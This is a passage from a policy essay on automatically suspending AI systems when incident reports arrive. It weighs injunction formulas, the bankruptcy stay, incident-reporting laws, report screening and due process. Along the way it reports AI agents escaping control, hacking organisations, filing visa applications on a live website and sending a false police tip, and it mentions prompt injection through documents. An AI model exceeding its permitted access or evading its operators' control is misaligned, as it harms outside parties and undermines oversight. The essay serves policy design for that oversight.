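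His case also shows what r depends on. A maker of surgical staplers had cut off its distributor, which was holding between $10 million and almost $30 million of unsold stock. The distributor could sue for damages, but the manufacturer was insolvent and probably could not pay them. This made the loss irreparable, more than any difficulty in measuring it did. Likewise, if an AI operator has no money, a right to compensation from it leaves r near zero. Bray notes that a defendant can sometimes avoid an injunction by posting a bond that covers the plaintiff's losses. An operator that set aside money to cover misdirected payments would raise r, and a report would then have to be more likely to be true to justify a halt.

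The two formulas give different answers, because Posner counts the cost of halting only if the halt turns out to be a mistake.

| Share recoverable (r) | Lasting harm per day if the report is true | Halt when p is above | Under Posner's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $400,000 | 15% | 13% |
| 50% | $200,000 | 30% | 23% |
| 80% | $80,000 | 75% | 43% |
| 90% | $40,000 | never | 60% |

Posner's approach makes sense in a lawsuit between two parties. If the plaintiff is right, the defendant had no right to carry on, and stopping cost it only what obeying the law would have cost. But the businesses that relied on the payments agent did nothing wrong, and they lose $60,000 a day during a halt whether or not the report is true. Even if it is true, 96% of the money was going to the right place. Posner would let a judge add harm to third parties to either side, but anything added to the defendant's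 side is still multiplied by the chance that the injunction is a mistake.

His version handles the operator's own lost profits better, because an operator has a weak claim to money it would have earned by running a faulty system. A careful drafter would count users' losses in full and count the operator's losses only if the report proves false.

### What the formula leaves out

The obvious difficulty is estimating p, because nobody may have any idea whether a report is true when it arrives. Small changes can also decide the outcome. In Leubsdorf's welfare example, lowering the plaintiff's chance of winning from 40% to 38% reverses the result, to $60.80 against $62. The remedies scholar Douglas Laycock, whom Bray quotes at length, argues that more data would not solve the problem, because each variable stands for a range of possible developments and has no single value even in theory. Judges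 can still balance in rough terms, such as strong case or weak case, severe harm or some harm.

A rough estimate of p is sometimes enough. Suppose p is known only to lie between 5% and 40%. If 80% of the money is recoverable, the threshold is 75%, so the agent should keep running because the whole range is below it. If none is recoverable, the threshold is 15%, which falls inside the range. The formula then does not settle the matter, and the remaining question is whether p is above 15%. H, r and C are easier than p to estimate before anything goes wrong, so a regulator could calculate a system's threshold when the operator first deploys it and then need to estimate only p when a report comes in.

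Bray reaches a similar conclusion about injunctions. Predictions of who will win are especially unreliable early in a case, so he would use them mainly to turn away applicants who cannot raise a serious question, and then concentrate on the harms. The screening stage is the equivalent filter for incident reports.

Catastrophic harm is harder to deal with because H is an average, and a rare disaster can account for most of it. Suppose that, if the report is true, there is a 5% chance that the fault will spread until the agent misdirects all $10 million a day. The average harm is then $880,000 a day (95% of $400,000 plus 5% of $10 million), and more than half of it comes from the unlikely case. If none of the harm is recoverable, the threshold drops from 15% to about 7%. Recovery also becomes less certain, because an operator that can refund $400,000 may not be able to refund $10 million.

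The formula stops being useful for larger disasters. If somebody reports that a system is escaping its operator's control, H could be so large that almost any value of p justifies a halt, even the p of a fabricated report. Ignoring such harms would also be wrong. It is probably more sensible to exclude these cases from the formula, define in advance the few kinds of evidence that count, and halt whenever one appears.

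The formula also adds up losses without regard to who bears them. At r = 90%, the payments agent would keep running under the formula even if everybody knew the report was true, because a lasting loss of $40,000 a day is less than $60,000. The payees would bear that loss so that the businesses could keep the convenience of the agent. A legislature could reasonably refuse to allow this, or allow it only if the businesses fully compensated the payees.

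Finally, the formula covers one day at a time, and p changes as people investigate. A halt that was right on Monday at p = 20% is wrong on Tuesday if checking the transaction logs has lowered p to 2%. Brooks (2023) argues that a court making an interim decision should weigh its option value, the benefit of keeping later choices open, because the court will get to reconsider. Bray criticizes the habit of assessing an injunction once and then leaving it in place until judgment.

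A halt below the threshold can also be justified if it leads the operator to find out sooner whether the agent is faulty. Suppose p is 12% and nothing is recoverable, so that one more day of running costs $48,000 on average and a day's halt costs $60,000. An operator that is losing business every hour may check its logs within a day, while one whose agent is still running may take a week. Letting the agent run for that week costs $336,000 on average. Halting it costs about $103,000 on average, made up of $60,000 for the first day and $43,200 for the other six, since there is a 12% chance that the agent is faulty and has to stay off. The advantage disappears if the fault shows up only in live use, because a halted agent then produces no new evidence.

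### A fixed rule or a decision in each case

So far we have assumed that somebody applies the formula to each report. Under an automatic suspension nobody does, at least at the start, but a legislature can still apply the same test to a whole class of reports.

In a hypothetical set of 100 reports of misdirected payments, each about a different agent like this one, reviewers eventually find 20 true, and none of the money can be recovered. Keeping all 100 agents off during the review costs users $6 million a day, while letting them run costs payees $8 million a day, so halting first is cheaper. If only 10 reports are true, letting the agents run costs $4 million a day, and a hearing-first rule is cheaper. A faster review reduces both totals in the same proportion, so the choice matters less, but it doesn't change which rule is cheaper.

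Nobody may know the chance that one particular report is true, but a regulator that keeps records can treat p as the share of past reports of that kind that were true. A new regulator will have no such records, which is a reason to begin with a narrow class of reports and widen it later.

Deciding case by case is better when an official can tell good reports from bad ones almost at once, or when C varies widely within the class. An agent that pays for office furniture and an agent that pays for a clinic's dialysis supplies may have the same error rate, but a rule that halts both on the same evidence will be badly wrong about one of them. The drafter can give the clinic's agent a different rule, but only if somebody thinks of the clinic in advance.

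Individual judgment has its own predictable errors, however, and Bray lists two that matter here. Judges pay more attention to the parties in front of them than to anyone else, and they tend to stick to an early view once they have announced it. In a hearing about the payments agent, the official would hear from an operator with lawyers and from one person who is missing $500. The other 799 people whose money went astray that day would probably not know about the hearing.

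## Which report triggers the halt, and who may file it

The bankruptcy stay can start without a judge because a petition is easy to recognize. It is an official form that names the debtor and the chapter of the Bankruptcy Code the debtor is filing under, and the debtor or its representative signs it under penalty of perjury. Filing costs money, and the eligibility rules mostly concern facts that can be checked in documents. For example, a domestic bank or insurance company cannot file, and an individual normally must have had credit counseling in the previous 180 days.

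A bankruptcy petition also contains little that could be false, since a debtor does not have to show that it is insolvent. An incident report, by contrast, contains an allegation that may be wrong.

Bankruptcy law adds safeguards when an outsider makes an allegation. Section 362(b)(23), in the text on govinfo, lets a landlord continue evicting a bankrupt tenant who has endangered the property or used illegal drugs there. The landlord must file a certification under penalty of perjury and serve it on the tenant. The exception to the stay takes effect only after 15 days, and if the tenant objects in time, the court must hold a hearing first.

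### When creditors file against a debtor

Creditors who want to force a debtor into bankruptcy face a stricter test than the debtor does. Under § 303(b), as printed in govinfo's *Involuntary cases*, at least three creditors must join the petition. Each needs a claim that is neither contingent (dependent on a later event) nor in bona fide dispute (a genuine disagreement about whether the debtor owes the money or how much). If the debtor has fewer than 12 creditors, one is enough, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Involuntary Bankruptcy* (2022).

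The claims must also exceed any liens securing them by a minimum amount, which was $16,750 at the time of *Williams v. Roos* (2021) and has been $21,050 since April 2025. If the debtor contests the petition, the creditors must show that it is generally not paying its debts. *In re HL Builders, LLC* (2020), from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas, begins, "Well-advised creditors have reason to be circumspect." Most creditors seem to be, since involuntary cases make up about one in 2,000 filings.

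Congress added the rule on disputed claims in 1984. Patterson Belknap's *Case Summaries* explains that creditors might otherwise use bankruptcy to coerce debtors into paying disputed claims. A customer disputing a bill could put the same pressure on the operator of the payments agent by threatening to report the agent unless the operator gives way.

Copying the 1984 rule word for word would go too far, because an operator could defeat any report by disputing it. Even in bankruptcy, the parties can argue about whether there is a dispute. Three creditors in *In re ArtiusID, Inc* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of Texas, 2024) filed over unpaid services. The company said their claims were in dispute, and the creditors replied that it had conceded several invoices. A rule for AI could require documents that leave less to argue about. For a misdirected payment, these might be the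 invoice with the supplier's account number and a bank record showing that the money went to a different account.

In an involuntary bankruptcy, the court examines the creditors' claims only after they have filed, when the stay is already in force. This is acceptable because the petition does not stop the debtor from trading. An incident report would stop the agent, so at least some of the checking has to happen before the halt takes effect.

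### The AI incident reports that already exist

A legislature could attach the halt to a report that companies already have to make. Four sets of rules are candidates.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Federal requirement, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of high-risk systems | Developers of frontier models, the ones trained with the most computing power | Large developers of frontier models | All AI companies |
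| What counts | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | Essentially California's definition | Incidents involving the company's models, with no binding definition |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Immediately |
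| Who receives it | The national market surveillance authority | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety agency for 24-hour reports | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The federal government, through a process still in preparation |
| What the recipient may do | Must take appropriate measures within 7 days, which can include a recall | Pass the report on and publish totals, but not order a halt | Supervise reporting, but not order a halt | No powers specified |

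Article 73 is the most promising of the four because the authority that receives the report can act on it. A developer may also send an incomplete first report and add to it later, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) recommends considering for severe incidents. But if the developer takes its full 15 days and the authority takes 7 more, the payments agent misdirects $8.8 million in the meantime. Article 73 also covers only high-risk systems, and because the high-risk rules have been postponed, it may have little effect before December 2027.

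SB 53 sets a much higher threshold for reporting. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials decided the Hugging Face break-in did not meet it, and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it. New York's law and a similar one in Illinois, both effective at the start of 2027, shorten the reporting deadline but keep essentially the same definition of a reportable incident. A halt tied to that definition would probably not have stopped any of the systems involved in the 2026 break-ins. SB 53 defines a catastrophic property loss as more than $1 billion from a single incident, an amount the payments agent would need nearly seven years to reach.

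The federal requirement is broad but vague. On October 9, 2026, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose incidents and remedy them. Anthropic had just reported that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force's statement called disclosure a national security obligation but specified no penalties or means of enforcement. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting a few days later. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) says the duty covers "rogue behavior," which companies must remediate immediately. That might sometimes mean a halt, but the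 company would decide whether one was needed.

Three federal agencies published voluntary guidance the same month with a more exact definition. According to Hoefer's (2026) summary in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, a "control incident" happens when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if no outsider is affected. A near miss is an event that made such an incident reasonably foreseeable but stopped short of one.

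This definition suits an agent that escapes from a test. It fits the payments agent poorly, because software that misreads account numbers can lose $400,000 a day without breaching any limit. The guidance also excludes incidents caused mainly by an attacker, for example one who hides instructions in a document that the agent reads. That exclusion makes sense for research into why models misbehave, but it would be a mistake in a halt rule, because money sent to a fraudster is lost whether or not the fraudster tricked the agent. A drafter probably needs one trigger based on harm for ordinary faults and another based on conduct for agents that evade control.

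Nobody appears to have published counts of reports under any of the four rules, so the number of halts those reports would trigger is unknown. California's Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymized annual totals in 2027. Both developers and the public can file reports with the office, so the totals might eventually give some idea of what outsiders report.

Lawmakers are moving toward emergency powers rather than automatic halts. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out recommendations for wider incident reporting and for state authority to order an immediate shutdown. The federal FRONTIER bill also combines incident reporting with an emergency authority, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

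Existing reports are also slow and informal. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta write that Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so when a newspaper asked. If an email to a general inbox could start a halt, the parties would argue about whether and when it had begun. Bankruptcy avoids most of these disputes by having one clerk's office receive the petition and record the time.

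### What each possible filer knows and wants

The operator of the payments agent has the transaction logs and could often confirm a fault within an hour. But it has the least reason to file, because filing would halt its own system, which it could switch off without telling anyone. Operators will therefore file only if the law requires it or offers them something in return.

**The developer** may notice the same fault at several customers before any one of them does. But it may not see the customers' logs, and it risks losing their business if it reports them. Developers can also be slow to notice what their own models do. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and Hoefer reports that the company detected it only in late September and told the police in early October.

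Some systems have no developer who can file a report, which is a reason to let independent parties do so. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models running on local machines could power a self-spreading computer worm. They also note that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools, many for finance and business operations. The payments agent could easily be one of these tools.

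**An injured person** knows about the harm but often doesn't know its source. Perez writes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could not have named the system to be halted. A supplier who is missing $500 may likewise not know that software chose the account.

Injured people also tend to complain to the company they dealt with. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem took it to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and to a government agency 10%. The operator's complaints staff may therefore know about a fault long before the regulator does.

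Requiring three complainants, as § 303(b) requires three creditors, would not work well at this scale. Suppose 0.1% of payments go astray even when the agent is working properly, because somebody mistyped an account number. That is 20 a day, and if a tenth of those payees complain, the regulator gets two reports a day about a healthy agent. If the reports are independent, three or more will arrive on about one day in three. A faulty agent would generate about 82 a day. A threshold of 20 reports in a day would almost never halt a healthy agent, and a faulty one would reach it in about six hours, after misdirecting nearly $100,000. In practice it would take longer, since payees do not notice a missing payment at once. The threshold also has to depend on how many payments the system makes.

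An independent evaluator can run tests and has no revenue at stake in the system. But it may stay quiet to keep the access it needs from the developer, or file too readily to keep a reputation for finding faults. A rule could limit filing to evaluators that meet set standards. California recently enacted laws providing for independent verification organizations and a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, and either could supply a list of eligible filers.

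A regulator usually learns about an incident from somebody else. Wei and Heim add that regulators may avoid asking for reports that would reflect badly on their own supervision. A halt that begins when the regulator files is an order-based halt, because an official has decided that the system should stop.

**An automatic monitor** is the fastest of the six. Suppose separate software compares each payment with a list of suppliers' registered accounts and stops the agent after four mismatches in any batch of 200, which is about 14 minutes of payments. A faulty agent makes about eight errors in a batch, so the monitor would usually stop it partway through the first batch, after four wrong payments worth about $2,000. At the healthy error rate of 0.1%, a false halt would happen about twice a year. But the operator normally chooses the threshold and maintains the list, and could raise the threshold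 or neglect the list. Because software cannot commit perjury, a named person would also have to certify the monitor and answer for changes to it.

There is a good case for accepting reports from several kinds of filer. Wei and Heim describe an emergency-room study in which staff identified most new incidents, but patients, families and hospital risk managers identified others. The required evidence can differ by filer. A monitor might need to provide only a count of mismatches, and an evaluator a signed test result that others can reproduce. Payees would need to provide enough documents to rule out ordinary mistakes.

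### Will operators stop reporting?

The main objection to the proposal is that operators will report fewer incidents if a report halts their own systems. Regulators would then learn less than they do now, and some faults would last longer.

Companies already have reasons to stay silent. Hoefer points out that a candid report may record what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, which could help prevent the next incident but could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as it was disclosing more rogue activity by its agents. In November the attorney general sued over the Hugging Face attack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Silence might not have protected OpenAI for long, because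 Hugging Face already knew that somebody had attacked it. But a company whose incident nobody else has noticed could reasonably decide to say nothing, and the prospect of a halt would make that more tempting.

The best-known answer comes from aviation, where the Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts voluntary reports from people who work in the field, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the system and removes the reporters' identities. With some exceptions, the Federal Aviation Administration cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since it began in 1975, according to Wei and Heim.

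The railroads have a similar program, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Some later left because they thought it ineffective, so protection alone is evidently not enough. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, where companies guard technical information from competitors and there are almost no labor unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programs. We also can't tell how many of the two million reports would have been filed without protection.

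Similarly, a pilot's report of a near collision does not ground the airline. The pilot's closest equivalent in an AI company is an employee who notices a fault, whose interests may differ from the company's. Employees should be able to report directly through a confidential channel, though Wei and Heim note that fear of reprisal persists even in anonymous schemes.

One solution is to separate the confidential report from the filing that halts the system. Wei and Heim find that few reporting schemes both support learning and hold companies accountable, because fines deter the people whose reports would be most instructive. A body without regulatory powers could collect confidential reports for learning, while a different office received the filings that trigger a halt. Confidential reports could not trigger a halt or be used as evidence for one.

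Only serious harm would require a filing. Near misses and faults that the operator has already fixed could go to the confidential body. If AI incidents resemble those in hospitals, this requirement would not apply to most reports. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

A body that promises confidentiality faces a difficult choice when harm is continuing. If it learned that a payments agent was still losing $400,000 a day, it would have to break its promise or let the losses continue. It would be better to exclude continuing serious harm from the promise at the start, and to say so on the form. Some operators would then hide those cases, but the other filers could still report them.

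Automatic halts can reduce the total time that faulty systems run even if they lead operators to report fewer faults. Suppose that without automatic halts, operators report 60 of every 100 faults, and that a reported fault runs for another 10 days before someone stops it, while an unreported one runs for 40. The faults then run for 2,200 days in total (60 × 10 plus 40 × 40). With automatic halts, reported faults stop at once, but unreported ones still run for 40 days each. If operators report only 45 faults, the other 55 run for the same total of 2,200 days. In this example, automatic halts therefore reduce the total as long as reports fall by less than a quarter.

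That quarter is 10 days divided by 40, and the same division works for other figures. The faster authorities already deal with reported faults, the smaller the drop in reporting that would cancel out the benefit of an automatic halt. The calculation leaves out the harm from halting systems that turn out to be sound, so an even smaller drop would be enough.

Making reports compulsory helps, but companies look for gaps in the definition. Wei and Heim describe research by Kesari, which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity-theft complaints by 10.1% on average. But in states that exempted encrypted data, companies did not report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Data-breach complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. An operator facing a halt would have an even stronger reason to read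 the definition narrowly, so a fixed number of misdirected payments would be a safer trigger than a term such as "serious malfunction".

Several proposals would reward companies for reporting incidents candidly. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends pilot safe harbors, which would protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly. In November 2026 the White House task force urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage such reporting, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from a software company. But legal protection would not make up for the revenue an operator loses during a halt.

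A financial incentive could encourage operators to report their own faults. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they take part in good faith. If an operator would lose more of its deposit by concealing a fault than it would lose in revenue by reporting it, reporting is cheaper, provided there is a fair chance that somebody will discover the concealment.

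### Screening reports before the halt

Many reports will be false, however carefully a rule limits who may file. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) identifies how to triage incident information as one of the early design choices for California as it implements SB 53. When suspension is automatic, triage determines whether the rule does more good than harm.

Suppose 1,000 reports arrive, each about a different payments agent, and 50 of them are true. If every report triggers a halt, only 5% of the halts are justified, well below the 15% needed to make halting such an agent worthwhile when nobody can recover the money. Now suppose a quick screen passes 90% of the true reports and 10% of the false ones.

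| | True reports | False reports | Total | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Passed by the screen | 45 | 95 | 140 | 32% |
| Rejected by the screen | 5 | 855 | 860 | 0.6% |

About two thirds of the remaining halts are mistakes, but the 32% that are correct is well above the 15% needed to break even. Each day the halts last, the unscreened rule costs users $60 million and saves payees $20 million, while the screened rule costs users $8.4 million and saves payees $18 million. The screen rejects five true reports, so $2 million a day still goes astray.

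The screen could be much worse and still be useful. With 5% of reports true and a threshold of 15%, it has to pass true reports only about 3.4 times as often as false ones, and it passes them nine times as often. But if victims can recover 80% of the money, the threshold rises to 75%, and a screen that passes 90% of the true reports can let through at most 15 of the 950 false ones.

The share of justified halts also depends on who keeps filing. Even with the screen, it falls to 15% if false reports rise to about 2,550 while true ones stay at 50, or if operators stop reporting and true reports drop from 50 to 19. Discouraging honest reports therefore means that fewer faults are found and a larger share of halts affect sound systems.

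A screen can check that an eligible person signed the report under penalty of perjury, that the report identifies a system and a listed kind of harm, and that the required documents are attached, all without establishing whether the report is true. A clerk with a checklist might finish within an hour. It is unknown whether such a check would reject 90% of false reports, and a regulator would have to test it on past reports before relying on it. If the clerk also has to hear the operator's side before the halt begins, the rule becomes a hearing-first rule.

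## Halting a system before its operator is heard

Screening would keep out most false reports, but in the example of 1,000 reports, 95 of the 140 halts would still stop agents with nothing wrong with them. Their operators would lose business before any official had heard from them. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the U.S. Constitution bar the federal and state governments from taking a person's liberty or property without due process of law. This normally requires notice and a hearing before the loss, but courts have long accepted that some hearings can be held afterward.

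Constitutional due process rules bind only governments. A cloud provider that cuts off a customer as their contract allows doesn't owe the customer a constitutional hearing. But if a statute requires an operator to suspend its system whenever a stranger files a report, the stranger is using the government's power, and a court would almost certainly apply the due process rules.

### Weighing the loss against the delay

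The usual test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped before holding a hearing. Courts now use it in very different disputes. In the Southern District of New York's *J.M.P. v. Arteta* (2025), a case about immigration detention, Judge Dale Ho weighed three things:

- how much the person stands to lose;
- the risk that the procedure will take it away by mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk;
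- the government's interest, including what the extra safeguards would cost.

Eldridge lost partly because the decision to stop his benefits rested largely on written medical reports, and he had been able to answer in writing. He could also have a full hearing later and receive the unpaid benefits if he won. The operator of the payments agent could not expect similar compensation unless the law provided for it.

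The test resembles the formula for deciding when a halt is worth its cost, but it may leave out the people who rely on the system. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that residents of a nursing home had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's approval for public funding, because the decision affected them only indirectly. By the same reasoning, the businesses losing $60,000 a day during a halt would probably have no right to a hearing. A legislature that wants their losses considered has to write that into the rule.

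The value of a hearing before the halt depends on how soon the operator could get one afterwards. Suppose again that there are 140 agents, and that an official needs four hours to hear each operator and always reaches the right answer. If the official hears the operators first, the 45 faulty agents misdirect $3 million during those four hours. If all 140 agents stop first, their users lose $1.4 million over the same period, so halting first is cheaper. But if operators have to wait two days for a hearing after the halt, the users of the 95 sound agents lose $11.4 million, and hearing the operators first would have been better.

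### What the Supreme Court has allowed and struck down

Seven Supreme Court cases involve a situation close to that of an operator whose system is suspended after an incident report. In each, someone lost the use of property or a license before having a chance to object.

| Case | What happened | Who started it, and on what basis | Review afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972) | Seizure of a stove and a stereo | The seller, with a form that a court clerk stamped | At the eventual trial | Struck down |
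| *Mitchell v. W. T. Grant* (1974) | Seizure of household appliances | The seller, with sworn facts that a judge checked | Immediately, on request | Upheld |
| *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) | 15-day suspension of a racehorse trainer | State racing officials, after a drug test on the horse | No guaranteed date | Suspension without a prior hearing allowed, but the lack of prompt review struck down |
| *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979) | 90-day suspension of a driver's license | A state registrar, on a police officer's sworn report that the driver had refused a breath test | Same day, on request | Upheld |
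| *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) | Orders to stop mining | Federal inspectors, on finding an immediate danger | Answer within five days to a request for temporary relief | Upheld |
| *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) | Suspension of a bank president | The banking regulator, after a grand jury indicted him | Hearing within 30 days, decision within another 60 | Upheld |
| *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991) | $75,000 claim placed on a man's house | A person suing him over an alleged assault, with a short affidavit that a judge accepted | Promptly | Struck down |

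Public officials started four of the halts without a private party's request, and the Court allowed all four. Private parties started the other three, and the Court rejected two of those. In one of the rejected cases, Margarita Fuentes had bought a stove and a stereo on credit and stopped paying after a dispute over the stove's servicing. The seller filled in a form at the courthouse, and a sheriff took both items the same day. The Court objected that "private parties, serving their own private advantage, may unilaterally invoke state power". It accepted that government may sometimes seize property without a hearing, but the cases it cited involved an urgent need, an important public interest, and an official who had decided under a narrow statute that the seizure was necessary.

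A judge's approval does not help if the judge cannot tell who is right. The judge in *Doehr* had read a five-sentence affidavit from the man who claimed that Doehr had assaulted him, and one person's account of a fight is poor evidence of who started it. In *Mitchell*, by contrast, the seller had to show that the buyer owed money on the goods and had missed payments, which documents can largely settle. The official halts also mostly rested on something that could be checked, such as a laboratory result, a refusal witnessed by a police officer, or a grand jury's indictment. *Hodel* is the exception, since an inspector has to judge how dangerous a mine is. The Court allowed the halt there because failing to stop a dangerous mine could kill people.

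Incident reports fall on both sides of this line. An automatic monitor's count of mismatched payments is much like the drug test on the horse, if somebody can vouch for the monitor. A supplier's invoice and a bank record showing that the money went elsewhere are like the seller's paperwork in *Mitchell*. But a customer's statement that the agent "is behaving strangely" has the same weakness as the affidavit against Doehr, and a reviewer probably could not fix it without asking the operator.

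Slow review can make a justified halt unconstitutional. New York had good reason to suspend Barchi, the trainer, but he could have served his whole 15-day suspension before anyone heard his side. Mallen, the bank president, could wait up to 90 days, and the Court accepted this partly because a grand jury had already found probable cause against him. But fast review does not make a halt with a weak basis constitutional. In *Doehr*, the Court struck down Connecticut's procedure even though it offered a prompt hearing. The claim on Doehr's house only made it harder to sell or mortgage, and he went on living there, so the procedure affected him much less than switching off a working payments agent would affect its operator.

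### Why the bankruptcy stay is on firmer ground

The bankruptcy stay bears a mostly superficial resemblance to *Fuentes*. In both, a private party files a form, a clerk stamps it, and the law immediately restrains people who have had no hearing.

A creditor keeps its property during the stay. The bank in the warehouse example still has its lien but temporarily cannot enforce it. If the building loses value during the stay, the bank can demand adequate protection. House drafters traced this safeguard in the 1978 law to the Fifth Amendment's protection of property.

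A hearing before the stay takes effect would also correct little, because a bankruptcy petition contains so little that could be false.

Unlike the bankruptcy stay, an automatic suspension triggered by a stranger's incident report halts a running business on an allegation that may well be wrong, and the operator cannot recover a day's lost business by restarting. So a drafter can't defend the suspension by pointing out that courts have accepted the stay for decades.

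### The immigration rule that let one side block release

A rule on immigration detention, also called an automatic stay, is a better guide to how judges would react. When an immigration judge orders a detainee's release on bond, the Department of Homeland Security can block the release just by filing a form announcing that it will appeal. The government introduced the current version of this power in October 2001, after the September 11 attacks.

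Five of the six people who commented on the rule said it violated due process, and several courts agreed in the early 2000s, according to *Günaydın v. Trump* (2025), a decision of the federal district court in Minnesota. The final rule of 2006 required a senior lawyer at the department to certify that the detention had a factual and legal basis, and it set a 90-day limit, which the government can extend.

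The department used the rule three times between 2020 and 2024, then 877 times between July 1 and September 16, 2025, according to *ICE Uses Obscure 9/11 Rule to Keep Immigrants Detained* (Moses, 2025). The certification requirement evidently did little to limit its use. A filing that takes almost no effort can go from rare to routine as soon as the filer's policy changes, and the same could happen with incident reports.

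The department also used the rule against J.M.P. On September 19, 2025, an immigration judge ordered his release on a $15,000 bond at a hearing that ended at 1:39 p.m. A charity offered to pay the bond at 1:57, and the department filed its form at 2:59. Its lawyer later told Judge Ho that the stay was "essentially triggered by DHS checking a box".

Ho ruled for J.M.P., finding a high risk of error for several reasons. An immigration judge had already heard both sides and found too little evidence to keep J.M.P. locked up. J.M.P. had no chance to respond before the stay took effect. The government did not have to prove anything to get the stay, and the regulation set no standard for who should be subject to it. The power to impose it also belonged to the party that had just lost, which the Minnesota court called "anomalous in our legal system".

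The government had tried to avoid this ruling by withdrawing the automatic stay and asking the immigration appeals board for an ordinary one. Two hours later, a single board member who had neither J.M.P.'s evidence nor the immigration judge's reasons granted it in three sentences. The Southern District of New York considered this stay no better than the automatic one, because it was discretionary only in name. A rule for suspending AI systems could fail in the same way if an overworked official approved a suspension for every report.

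Most other judges agree. By late November 2025, Moses reports, federal trial courts had ruled more than 50 times that the department's use of the rule violated due process, and the government's lawyers in Manhattan could cite only two decisions in its favor. In January 2026 Susan Prose, a magistrate judge in Colorado, ordered the release of a man whose family had already paid a $25,000 bond. According to The Gazette's *Judge warns against expansive use of post-9/11 rule in immigration detentions*, she found that the government had no strong interest in holding him after an immigration judge had found him suitable for release, and she doubted that the department was staying within the rule's intended purpose.

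These are trial court rulings, which do not bind other courts. The Supreme Court will consider a different question, whether the government may detain many of the same people with no bond at all, according to Law360's *Justices To Review Trump's No-Bond Migrant Detention Policy*.

Judges may be less ready to reject an automatic suspension of an AI system. J.M.P. was in jail, and courts protect physical liberty more strongly than business revenue. He had also won his hearing, whereas a halt on a first report overrides nobody's decision. The rulings apply much more directly once an operator has persuaded a reviewer to let its agent restart. The filer should not then be able to stop the agent again just by announcing an appeal.

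### Urgent orders in Europe

European law starts from a similar position. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would harm them, and the EU's Court of Justice applies the same principle to national authorities when they carry out EU law. The right has exceptions for urgent cases.

Market surveillance authorities follow more exact rules, which also govern their measures under Article 79 of the AI Act. An authority must normally give a company at least 10 working days to respond before restricting its product. It can skip this step if health, safety or another protected public interest makes the matter too urgent, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. In 10 working days, the payments agent would misdirect another $5.6 million, and the authority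 could act sooner only if financial loss counted as urgent enough.

Italy's data protection authority has used urgent powers against AI services several times. It restricted the companion chatbot Replika in February 2023 and ChatGPT in March. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on April 28 after agreeing to changes. The authority heard the company only after the halt, but it did so within days and gave the company a definite way to resume service.

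The authority's 2025 order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek is harder to classify, because the companies behind the chatbot had a chance to speak first, though a short one. On January 28, according to Digital Policy Alert (2025), the authority asked them how they handled personal data and gave them 20 days to answer. Two days later it barred them from processing Italian users' data, with immediate effect. The Italian Data Protection Authority's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the order followed a reply in which the companies said that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority considered this reply wholly inadequate.

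Romano, in *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation*, describes the order as immediate and definitive, although the authority opened an investigation at the same time. He cites a provision of EU data protection law that allows temporary or permanent limits. An urgent halt with no end date needs a stronger justification than a pause for investigation, because nobody has to revisit it.

In each of these cases an authority had looked at the service and decided to act. It is unclear how the right to be heard would apply to a halt triggered by a private report, without an official decision. The operator would have nobody to address beforehand, and a court would probably focus on whether the halt was proportionate and how easily the operator could challenge it.

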